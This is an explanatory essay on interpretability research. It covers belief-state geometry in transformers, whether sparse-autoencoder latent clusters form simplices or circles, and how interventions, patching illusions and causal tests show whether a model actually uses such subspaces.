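At first, each step has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the step that always gives 1 as from the random step. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is 0, the step after that is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

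These probabilities make up the reader's belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and a token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Beliefs about three states fit in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights are its barycentric coordinates:

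$$p = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_3 c_3, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

For a belief state, the weights are the probabilities. If we order the steps as fixed 0, fixed 1 and random, the belief after a first digit of 1 is (1/3, 0, 2/3). This point lies on an edge of the triangle, two thirds of the way from the first corner to the third. With $K$ states, the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with $K$ corners in $K-1$ dimensions.

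Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a three-state process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations trace the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the regression put every point at the centre.

The transformer can also separate beliefs that give the same next-token prediction. In the process above, a reader who has seen "01" knows that a random digit comes next, while one who has seen "10" is unsure whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both give each digit a 50% chance, but their predictions for later digits differ. For a process in which many beliefs share a next-token prediction, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) better than they matched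 distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ of 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this.

If text depends on several hidden variables, a model could represent a separate belief about each. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that beliefs about independent variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. Three variables with three states each would need only 6 dimensions, instead of 26 for a belief about all 27 combinations. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* adds that training on text from many sources should make these subspaces sparse, because each belief grows or shrinks with how well the context fits its source. Together, these proposals give a theoretical reason to expect the sparse, multi-dimensional features that Engels and colleagues proposed.

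### Searching for simplices

Levinson used k-subspace clustering to group the decoder directions of an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. This method assigns each direction to the nearest of several low-dimensional subspaces, refits each subspace to its assigned directions, and repeats. The common k-means method follows the same steps with cluster centres instead of subspaces.

Unlike cosine clustering, this method can group four latents spaced at right angles around a weekday plane. However, the researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance (Levinson used 512 in one run and 768 in another).

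For each cluster, Levinson decoded only that cluster's latents and fitted a simplex to the resulting points with AANet, a method from *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (van Dijk, Tong and colleagues, 2019). AANet is an autoencoder whose middle layer holds barycentric coordinates, which are weights on the simplex's $K$ vertices. The encoder computes $K-1$ weights and sets the last to 1 minus their sum. The loss penalises negative weights among the first $K-1$, and also penalises their sum if it exceeds 1. The decoder turns the weights back into a data point.

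AANet can fit a bent simplex because its encoder and decoder are non-linear. Van Dijk and colleagues projected a triangle onto smaller and smaller spheres, and AANet still found its corners on spheres so small that five other methods failed. This flexibility also makes it easier to fit a simplex to data that has some other shape, such as a cloud with three arms.

Levinson fitted between two and seven corners to each cluster and looked for the number beyond which extra corners helped little. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed the screening. Eleven had three corners and two had four.

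A simplex on its own is weak evidence of a shared variable, because almost any few points in a space with thousands of dimensions are the corners of one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that animal categories form a simplex, but *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* shows that random, meaningless categories also form one.

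Levinson therefore also divided the latents at random into "null" clusters of the same sizes as the real ones and screened them in the same way. Only three null clusters passed, compared with 13 real ones, which Levinson takes as a sign of real low-dimensional structure. But k-subspace clustering groups latents whose directions lie close to a common subspace, and random division does not. That alone could make the real clusters pass more often, whether or not each describes one variable.

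### A toy model with known answers

Levinson first tried the search on a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. Three were versions of Mess3, and the other two had states that form a disk instead of a triangle. Each token combined the outputs of all five, giving 432 possible tokens. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

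The search found a separate cluster for each process. The clusters predicted the true beliefs with a mean $R^2$ of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. This is good evidence that clustering decoder directions can separate several belief geometries, even when the geometries share some directions. But Levinson reports the best of many settings, and nobody could use this score to choose a setting for a real model, because the true beliefs are unknown.

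Each latent in the toy model covered part of a geometry. In the best cluster, one latent fired near the top corner of the triangle and another near the base. Latents can tile a real belief simplex in this way, so tiling does not show that a group is spurious.

### The barycentric test

To tell a real mixture from what Levinson calls a "tiling artifact", the main test asks whether the barycentric coordinates predict the model's output better than any single latent does. It has four steps:

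1. Collect samples near the corners of the simplex, and separately from its interior.
2. Choose the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities vary most across the samples near the corners.
3. For each token, predict the logarithm of its probability by linear regression, once from all the coordinates and once from each latent alone, and score the predictions on held-out samples.
4. Compare the coordinates with the best latent for each token, and test whether the coordinates win more clearly than chance would allow.

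Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one of the two sets of samples, and no null cluster passed on either. The first number in a cluster's name is the number of clusters in that run.

| Cluster | Latents | What it seems to represent | Coordinates win near corners | Coordinates win in interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content, function or specialised words | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | Complexity of the syntax | 100% | 58% |
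| 512_504 | 22 | Syntactic role | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | Grammatical person and complexity | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | Grammatical person | 98% | 16% |
| Three null clusters | 17, 47 and 51 | – | 0% to 22% | 0% |

Levinson's paper contains two discrepancies that don't change the result. According to a caption, one null cluster passes in the interior, but the table below it shows zero wins for all three. Another table shows slightly lower win rates near the corners for two of the null clusters.

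The coordinates did better than the best latents by moderate margins. For cluster 512_181 near the corners, the coordinates reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.612, compared with 0.539 for the best latents. For 512_229, the values were 0.378 and 0.244.

### How separate detectors can pass

Levinson concludes that the five clusters encode a mixture that no single latent captures, and that this "directly" rules out the tiling artifact. The first conclusion follows from the results, at least for the tokens tested, but the second doesn't, because the test compares a triangle's two free coordinates with one latent.

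Suppose three unrelated latents are equally common and never fire together. Some token has a log-probability of −2 when the first fires, −4 when the second fires and −6 when the third fires. The coordinates identify which latent is active, so they predict the log-probability perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. The first latent alone separates its own samples from the rest but doesn't distinguish the second latent's samples from the third's, so its $R^2$ is 0.75. The third latent's $R^2$ is also 0.75, and the second's is 0. The coordinates therefore predict better than any single latent, even though there is no mixture and the latents are unrelated.

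The $p$-values also overstate the evidence. With 50 pairs, a cluster gets the smallest possible $p$-value, $2^{-50}$ or about $10^{-15}$, if the coordinates do better for every token. But the 50 probabilities come from the same samples and tend to move together. If they carried only as much information as five independent tokens, the smallest possible $p$-value would be about 0.03.

Three null clusters are too few for a firm comparison. Even if real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the 13 real clusters about 29% of the time. Two of the null clusters are also about twice as large as the largest real one. The test is harder for larger clusters because it compares the coordinates with the best latent for each token, and a cluster of 51 latents has many more candidates than a cluster of six.

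The test is too strict in one respect, because the next token's probability is linear in the belief state but its log-probability is not. If a token has a probability of 0.9 in one state and 0.001 in another, an even mixture of the two gives it a probability of about 0.45. The natural logarithm of that is −0.8, while the average of the two states' log-probabilities is −3.5. A linear model of log-probabilities can therefore fail in the interior of a simplex even if the coordinates are the model's exact beliefs.

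### Steering and cluster 768_596

Levinson also steered Gemma by adding a direction that points towards one corner of a simplex. A second language model judged whether the text that followed matched the description of that corner. The test included only clusters for which the judge could recognise at least two corners in ordinary text, and eight of the 13 qualified. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419. The null clusters, which are random groups, scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so one null cluster did better than seven of the eight real ones. Levinson accepts that steering separates real clusters from null ones poorly.

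The exception is 768_596, which has the top score, 0.419. Levinson stresses that it is the only cluster where prediction and steering agree. But none of the other four passing clusters qualified for steering, so no other cluster could have shown this agreement.

Its three corners seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. The third corner is unreliable. The judge recognised it only 6.9% of the time in ordinary text, although 78% of the samples near a corner were near this one. Levinson calls it a "phantom vertex" and thinks it may be a common default state. Steering worked best between the other two corners, with 67% success in one direction and 43% in the other.

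The six latents behave much like separate detectors. One latent supplies 99% of the group's activity at the first corner, another supplies 97% at the second corner, and a third supplies all of it at the third corner. The automatically generated descriptions of these three latents are "code-related terms and programming concepts", "references to non-profit organizations and charitable donations" and "conversational expressions and phrases". Such descriptions are often incomplete, but these do not suggest that the group represents a single variable for grammatical person.

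The interior samples also suggest that the latents are separate detectors. On these samples, the coordinates had a mean $R^2$ of −0.003, no better than predicting a constant, while the best latent reached 0.093. The log-probability problem might explain a weak result, but a real mixture should still do better than this. The example with three unrelated latents shows that the coordinates can succeed near the corners without a mixture.

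The two clusters that passed on both sets of samples are stronger candidates for being more than separate detectors, though neither has a clear meaning. In 512_229, one latent supplies nearly all the activity at two of the three corners, so these corners probably differ mainly in how strongly that latent fires. AANet can turn that strength into a non-linear coordinate, while the regression it is compared with can use it only linearly. In 512_181, two latents contribute about equally at one corner, which looks less like separate detectors. Levinson suggests that this cluster may encode a real variable that is hard to put into words, or combine several overlapping distinctions.

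### A stricter control

The simplest improvement would be to compare the coordinates with an equal number of latents. For a triangle, these would be the best two latents, chosen on the training samples and scored on the rest. Comparing the coordinates with all the latents in the group would show whether the simplex summarises the group well.

Even this would not fully separate a mixture from a set of detectors, because the coordinates are computed from the latents and cannot contain information that the latents lack. A better null group would therefore consist of latents known to be unrelated but with the same firing rates, strengths and overlaps as those in a real group. With a few hundred such groups for each real one, we could see how often unrelated detectors do as well as the real group. Resampling whole documents would account for the dependence between tokens.

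The theory also predicts that the current coordinates and the next token together determine the next coordinates, because a belief changes by a fixed rule. A set of separate detectors would meet this prediction only by accident. Levinson's test does not check the prediction because it treats each position separately. Testing it on natural text would require learning the rule from some documents and checking it on others, and the variable might depend on much more than the next token. The toy model would be a good place to start because its update rules are known.

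### Later work on larger models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that large models can hold belief simplices. The researchers gave six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed.

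Their controls check whether the model represents only its next-token predictions, a possibility that Levinson's test doesn't rule out. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences where each letter depended at most on the previous one, so some of the high $R^2$ has a simpler source. When the researchers replaced the belief part of the activation, the model's output moved towards the prediction for the new belief.

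Balcells and colleagues fitted probes to known true beliefs, and they note that evidence from unsupervised methods is still missing. Running Levinson's search on the same sequences would provide some of that evidence and test the search on a large model where the right answer is known.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in ordinary prose by steering Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated SAE decoder directions at a time as it wrote. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The first model could therefore get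 most of its score by recognising the eight directions, without learning the ring.

The models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Averaging the first model's activations for each state gave a ring in the right order, but this was partly an artifact, because activations just after a switch still carried traces of the neighbouring state. When Jerpelea removed these traces by using only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main principal components. A circle fitted in the true order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The effect is small, since the average over all orders must be 2/7, or about 29%. Still, it shows that a model can turn unrelated directions into one ordered variable because of how they follow each other in text. A search that compares only directions,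 or only checks which latents fire on the same token, cannot use that information.

In more natural settings, the shapes may not be simplices. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) followed a model's ratings of emotions such as happiness and fear through a story, and found that the ratings move along a low-dimensional surface that also appears in the activations. Similar emotions lie close together on this surface, whereas the corners of a simplex have no such order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports curved surfaces for a model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a series of numbers. AANet could bend a simplex to fit such a surface, but its corners would then mark only the extremes of a continuous range, not separate hidden states.

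## Does the model compute with the subspace?

A group of latents can trace a circle even if no later layer uses it. GPT-2 has clear circles for the days and months, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right, where random guessing would average 7. On similar prompts about months, it got 10 of 144 right, where guessing would average 12. Having the circles is therefore not enough for calendar arithmetic, though GPT-2 may use them for something else, such as continuing a list of days.

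Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. An answer counted as right if the model scored the correct day or month above all the others. Neither model could solve the same kind of sum when it was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Their ability therefore seems to depend on the calendar words, which both models represent in circles.

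### Moving the point on the circle

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the day inside the model without changing the prompt. They collected the activations at the day's token for all 49 prompts and kept the top five principal components. They then fitted a circular probe in these five dimensions. The probe is a linear map to a plane that places each day as close as possible to its position on a unit circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position and ran the remaining layers.

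Let $W$ be the projection onto the five components, $P$ the probe and $\bar{x}$ the average activation over all the prompts. With the projection of the average written out, the edited activation is

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\text{Thursday}) - P W \bar{x}\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ turns a shift in the plane into the smallest shift of the five components that produces it.

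The edit replaces everything outside the circle with the average over the 49 prompts, so the original activation for Monday does not appear in the formula. The prompts contain each day equally often, so the average keeps what they have in common and is not weighted towards any day. Without this step, other parts of the activation could still encode Monday, and later layers could use them to restore the original answer.

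One of the paper's baselines suggests that this does happen. The researchers copied all five components from a prompt about the new day but left the rest of the activation unchanged. This usually had less effect than the circular edit, although the circle lies inside those five components and can't hold more information about the day than they do. The circular edit probably worked better because it also removed traces of the old day from the rest of the activation.

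The averaging also means a successful edit shows only that later layers can get the day from the circle when nothing else provides it. They might still rely on something else when the rest of the activation is intact.

The researchers made 294 such changes of day and 1,584 changes of month. They measured each one using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, by subtracting the logit of the answer for the new day from that of the original answer. A lower result means a stronger intervention. In the early layers of both models, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token, so editing the day's own token in later layers has little effect.

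### Points off the circle

To test more of the plane than the seven weekday positions, Engels and colleagues intervened at layer 5 of Mistral with 2,100 positions, covering 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The day the model ranked highest depended on the angle. A representation along a single line couldn't produce this pattern, so the result supports treating the plane as one two-dimensional representation.

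The sweep doesn't show how later layers read the plane. They could have seven separate readers, each measuring how far the point lies in the direction of one day, and select the day with the highest reading. The region for each day would then be a wedge with borders halfway between that day and its neighbours. The sweep would look much the same if the model instead computed the angle and rotated it to add two days.

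### The plane found through latents

The circular probe does not involve an SAE, so its success is not direct evidence about latents. To test the latents, Engels and colleagues took the weekday cluster from their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral and projected the activations from the arithmetic prompts onto the plane of the cluster's second and third principal components, where the days again formed a circle. They then fitted a circular probe within this plane and repeated the intervention at layer 8 and neighbouring layers.

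| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the plane from the weekday latents | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| In the activations' five main components | −2.58 | 0.029 |

The values are average logit differences. At −2.01, the new answer is typically about 7.5 times as probable as the old one, and at −2.58 about 13 times. The plane from the latents therefore works nearly as well as a probe fitted directly to the activations at that layer. At layer 6, the plane works much better than the ordinary probe, which has almost no net effect and leaves the two answers about equally probable.

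Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature than the probe. One possible reason is that the SAE was trained on a large body of text, while the probe was trained on only 49 similar prompts. The probe could have picked up directions that happen to separate the days at layer 8 but mean little two layers earlier.

The test is partly supervised. A person recognised the weekday cluster among thousands and chose which two components to use, and fitting the circle used the correct labels. But the labels could influence the fit only a little, because a linear map from one plane to another has only four numbers. It can rotate, stretch, shear or reflect the plane, but it can't put shuffled days into calendar order, so the order must already have been present in the projected activations.

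The evidence covers only one plane in one model. Comparing it with planes from other clusters, especially clusters of time-related words, would make the evidence stronger. The measure also compares only two answers, so a third day could score higher than both. This is a real possibility because the average includes the 18 prompts that Mistral answered incorrectly before any edit.

### Removing and adding a learned group

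The groups in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* need no clustering, so an intervention can use a group's whole subspace. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group that best separated month names from other tokens, and another that best separated weekday names. They gave the model prompts that repeat a sentence, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the position of the first "Monday", they removed the activation's component in the weekday group's eight-dimensional subspace.

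The table shows the total probability that the model then gave to all month names or all weekday names as the next word.

| Removed from the activation | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| The selected group's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| The next-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| The other concept's group | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| A random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
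| A random vector of the same length | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The drop is large and selective. The last row shows that the size of the edit doesn't explain it, and the row for the other concept shows that the two groups aren't interchangeable calendar subspaces in the model. But about half of the probability remained. Later tokens may have received information about the name before layer 8, or the activation may also carry that information outside the group.

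The researchers also tried the reverse, replacing the name in the first sentence with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and adding a vector from the selected group at that position. At twice the vector's normal strength, the probability of month names rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from the control groups or in random directions raised these probabilities to at most 11.3%. The weekday vector also raised the probability of weekday names to 43.4% after phrases that call for a month, such as "Our lease ends in".

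These experiments measure whether the model names any weekday, not whether it names the right one, so they test the group but not the circle inside it. The added vector is also an average over all the names in a group, which largely cancels their differences and leaves what they have in common. In the cone-shaped clouds that Engels and colleagues found, that common part would be the axis of the cone, not the position around it. Removing all eight dimensions deletes both. A test of the circle would have to keep the shared component and swap only the part that distinguishes Monday from Thursday.

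### Moving between averages

Bhalla and colleagues varied the value of a variable itself, such as the day of the week, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each value, for example over all the "Wednesday" tokens, and moved activations step by step from one average to another. They used tasks that depend on the variable, such as naming a hex code's colour or describing a temperature in words. They report that the output changed smoothly and predictably, but give the results only as plots.

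A smooth change in the model's output along a path in the subspace is, alone, weak evidence that the model computes with the subspace. The output is a continuous function of the activations, so it will change without a jump along any straight path between two activations with different answers. It would be more informative if intermediate values appeared in the right order, such as "mild" between "cold" and "hot".

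Bhalla and colleagues also use curved manifolds to explain why steering with a single latent is often unreliable. Adding more of one decoder direction moves the activation along a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. The sweep in Mistral suggests that leaving the curve is not always a problem, because the angle still determined the answer at points well inside and outside the weekday circle. But those points all lay in the circle's plane, and a latent's direction may point partly out of it.

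The experiment supports the claim that the model uses these curves, but not the claim that a group of latents spans them, because the averages come from tokens with known values. It also doesn't isolate a small subspace, because the difference between two averages includes everything that changes with the variable.

### How a patch can mislead

Changing a subspace can change the output even if the model never uses that subspace to represent the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

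Suppose a model represents a yes-or-no variable as +1 or −1 along a direction $a$, but no later layer uses $a$. Changing the activation along a perpendicular direction $b$ would strongly affect the output, but on ordinary prompts the component along $b$ is always zero. The model computes its answer without using either direction. In coordinates along $a$ and $b$, a "yes" prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and a "no" prompt gives $(-1, 0)$.

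Patching $a$ has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching $b$ has no effect because both prompts have the same value there. But now suppose we patch the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The "yes" activation has a component of $0.71$ along $v$, and the "no" activation has $-0.71$. Replacing the first with the second gives

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt2\, v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0, -1).$$

The patch sets the coordinate along $b$ to −1, a value it never takes on an ordinary prompt, and the output changes. Patching from a "yes" prompt into a "no" prompt sets it to +1 instead. In both cases the patch uses the unread direction to switch on a dormant path, so the output follows the source prompt even though we haven't found the variable.

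Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and in the larger GPT-2 XL, when it recalls facts. The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such directions because many of its dimensions don't affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, the hidden layer has 3,072 units but the MLP writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues also describe a case where subspace patching did work, in a part of the model that earlier research had already linked to the variable.

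In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The arithmetic above is not in doubt, so the dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion. Whichever side is right, a successful patch is more convincing when it produces activations that the model would also produce on ordinary text.

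By that standard, the circular probe is fairly safe. A dormant direction hardly varies across ordinary prompts, so it contributes little to the top five principal components, and the edit changes the activation only within those components. The line-break patches in Claude 3.5 Haiku are protected in the same way, because they used principal components of the average activations. Moving an activation from one value's average to another's is safer still, because both averages are computed from activations the model produces for those values.

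Patching in the plane from the weekday latents is more likely to produce activations the model would not normally have. The plane's directions come from other text, and some could point partly along directions in which the activations for the arithmetic prompts never vary. Comparing each shift in the plane with the real difference between the average activations for the two days would check this. If the two are nearly parallel, the patch adds little that is new to the model.

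Removing a direction can also mislead. In the example, removing the component of $(1,0)$ along $v$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which also activates the dormant path. Comparing the result with removal of a random subspace would not reveal this problem, because a random subspace would contain almost none of either direction. Removing the whole plane of $a$ and $b$ leaves $(0,0)$, which does not activate $b$, so the wide groups of Dalili and Mahdavi may be safer to remove than a single misaligned direction.

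### Finding a subspace by its effect

If we already know the variable, we can search for its subspace by looking for the intervention that works best. This is the idea behind distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For the weekday task, the search would work like this:

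1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, with one variable for the starting day, one for the number of days to add and one for the answer.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions for the starting day, such as two.
3. Run the language model on two prompts, and replace the subspace's part of the first activation with that of the second.
4. Use the causal model to work out what the answer should now be.
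5. Adjust the subspace, but not the language model, until such swaps usually give that answer, then test it on new pairs of prompts.

If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap is

$$x' = x_1 + R^\top R\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations for the two prompts. Only the component inside the subspace changes, so the method doesn't need to average everything else, as the circular intervention does.

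This tests the fourth inference much more directly than an SAE does, because it selects the subspace for its effect on later layers. But that also makes it the method most vulnerable to dormant paths, since the search will use one if it improves the score. The search can also overfit, because a plane in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activations has 8,188 free parameters and there are only 49 weekday prompts. For the plane from the latents, the researchers fitted only four numbers to the task.

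Researchers can also use latents to identify possible new variables, which they can't do with a supervised search. If intervening on a plane learned from general text changes the model's answers on a task the plane wasn't fitted to, the result is less likely to be an artifact of the search. Finding nearly the same plane with both supervised search and clustering would be better evidence than either result alone.

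Latents are not always needed, even for unfamiliar shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a helix for whole numbers without an SAE. They noticed regular periods in the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99, and described a number $a$ by the value $a$ itself and the pairs

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

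A linear map turns the helix's coordinates into an activation. One of the helix's circles has period 10 and tracks the last digit. Replacing activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of the models' ability to add. In GPT-J, the researchers also traced how attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers to the last token, where MLPs build a helix for their sum. They had less success isolating the exact operation that combines the two helices.

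Researchers could have found the weekday circle in the same way, by listing the seven days and plotting their average activations. For familiar variables such as days and numbers, latents mainly save researchers from guessing the shape. Latents are more useful when the variable is unknown, but then there is no ready-made task for testing the subspace.

### Association and effect

Researchers searching for unknown variables usually look for latents, or groups of latents, whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then hope that changing them will change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested how often this works for single latents.

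Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the latent with the strongest association to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero was a much smaller edit, but it raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

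They define the effect of a small intervention as

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(x)^\top \nabla F(x)\big],$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the change made to the activation and $\nabla F(x)$ is the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to a small change in each direction. They prove that no score based only on activations and outputs from ordinary prompts can determine this effect in general. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction that never varies on those prompts, the prompts reveal nothing about how the model would respond. The dormant direction $b$ is an extreme case, with no association and a strong effect. The unread direction $a$ is the opposite.

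Even when the direction varies, association can mislead in three ways. First, a probe fits one average slope across prompts, but the model may be more sensitive to the direction on some prompts than on others. Second, a latent's activity usually comes with other changes in the activation, and the probe's slope for the latent includes their effects, although intervening on the latent would not make those changes. Third, the size of the edit may depend on the prompt, for example when ablating a latent that rarely fires. Guo and colleagues show that these three effects account for the whole gap between the probe's prediction and the true effect of a small intervention.

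The gap was large for all four combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The median ratio of the probe's prediction to the gradient-based effect ranged from tens to hundreds. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in only 17% to 35%. The probes may have done worse than chance because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that fires only earlier in the prompt.

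Cho and colleagues found a related difference among latents that respond to a single word. Removing the latent for a number changed the logit for that number by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. Both kinds of latent track their word closely, so close tracking is weak evidence that the model depends on a latent.

These results concern single latents, but the formula also applies to subspaces. If we swap the part of an activation that lies in a subspace, the effect is approximately

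$$(x_2 - x_1)^\top R^\top R\, \nabla F(x_1).$$

The gradient approximation of a patch's effect on an output $F$ depends only on the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every candidate cluster, so researchers could use the approximation to rank thousands of clusters and then run full patches on the best ones. This would add a measure of whether the model uses each subspace to a search that otherwise relies on geometry or joint firing. But the approximation holds only for small steps, and moving from Monday to Thursday is a large one. It also requires $F$ to be measurable, and for an unknown variable $F$ might have to be the model's overall next-token prediction.

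### Sufficient, necessary and traced

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) sets out criteria for judging circuits, the sets of model components that researchers think produce a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone, and necessary if removing it makes the model worse at the task. The same criteria apply to subspaces, and a subspace can meet one without meeting the other.

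Suppose a model stores the day of the week in two separate planes, and later layers can use either. Each plane is sufficient for the right answer when we average out everything else, but neither is necessary, because the other still works. Now suppose later layers also need a signal that the word names a day of the week. That signal is necessary but not sufficient, because it is the same for Monday and Thursday.

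The circular interventions in Mistral show that a plane is close to sufficient for the starting day when the rest of the activation is held at its average. Removing learned groups shows that some eight-dimensional subspaces are partly necessary for repeating a calendar word. Together, these results don't show that any one subspace is both sufficient and necessary, because the experiments used different subspaces and tasks.

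We also learn little from a subspace being necessary for a task if removing it would damage any task. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks across five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they found the circuits. Most of these circuits were necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. The groups for months and weekdays are more specific, since removing one barely affected the other's names.

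Tests of sufficiency and necessity don't identify which components read a subspace or what they compute from it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, and Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the number helices through GPT-J in a similar way. For the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues located the layers where the day moves to the last token, but their interventions don't identify the components that add two days to Monday. To find them, one could change Monday to Thursday in the weekday plane for one attention head or MLP at a time, leave every other component's input unchanged, and see which edits move the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.
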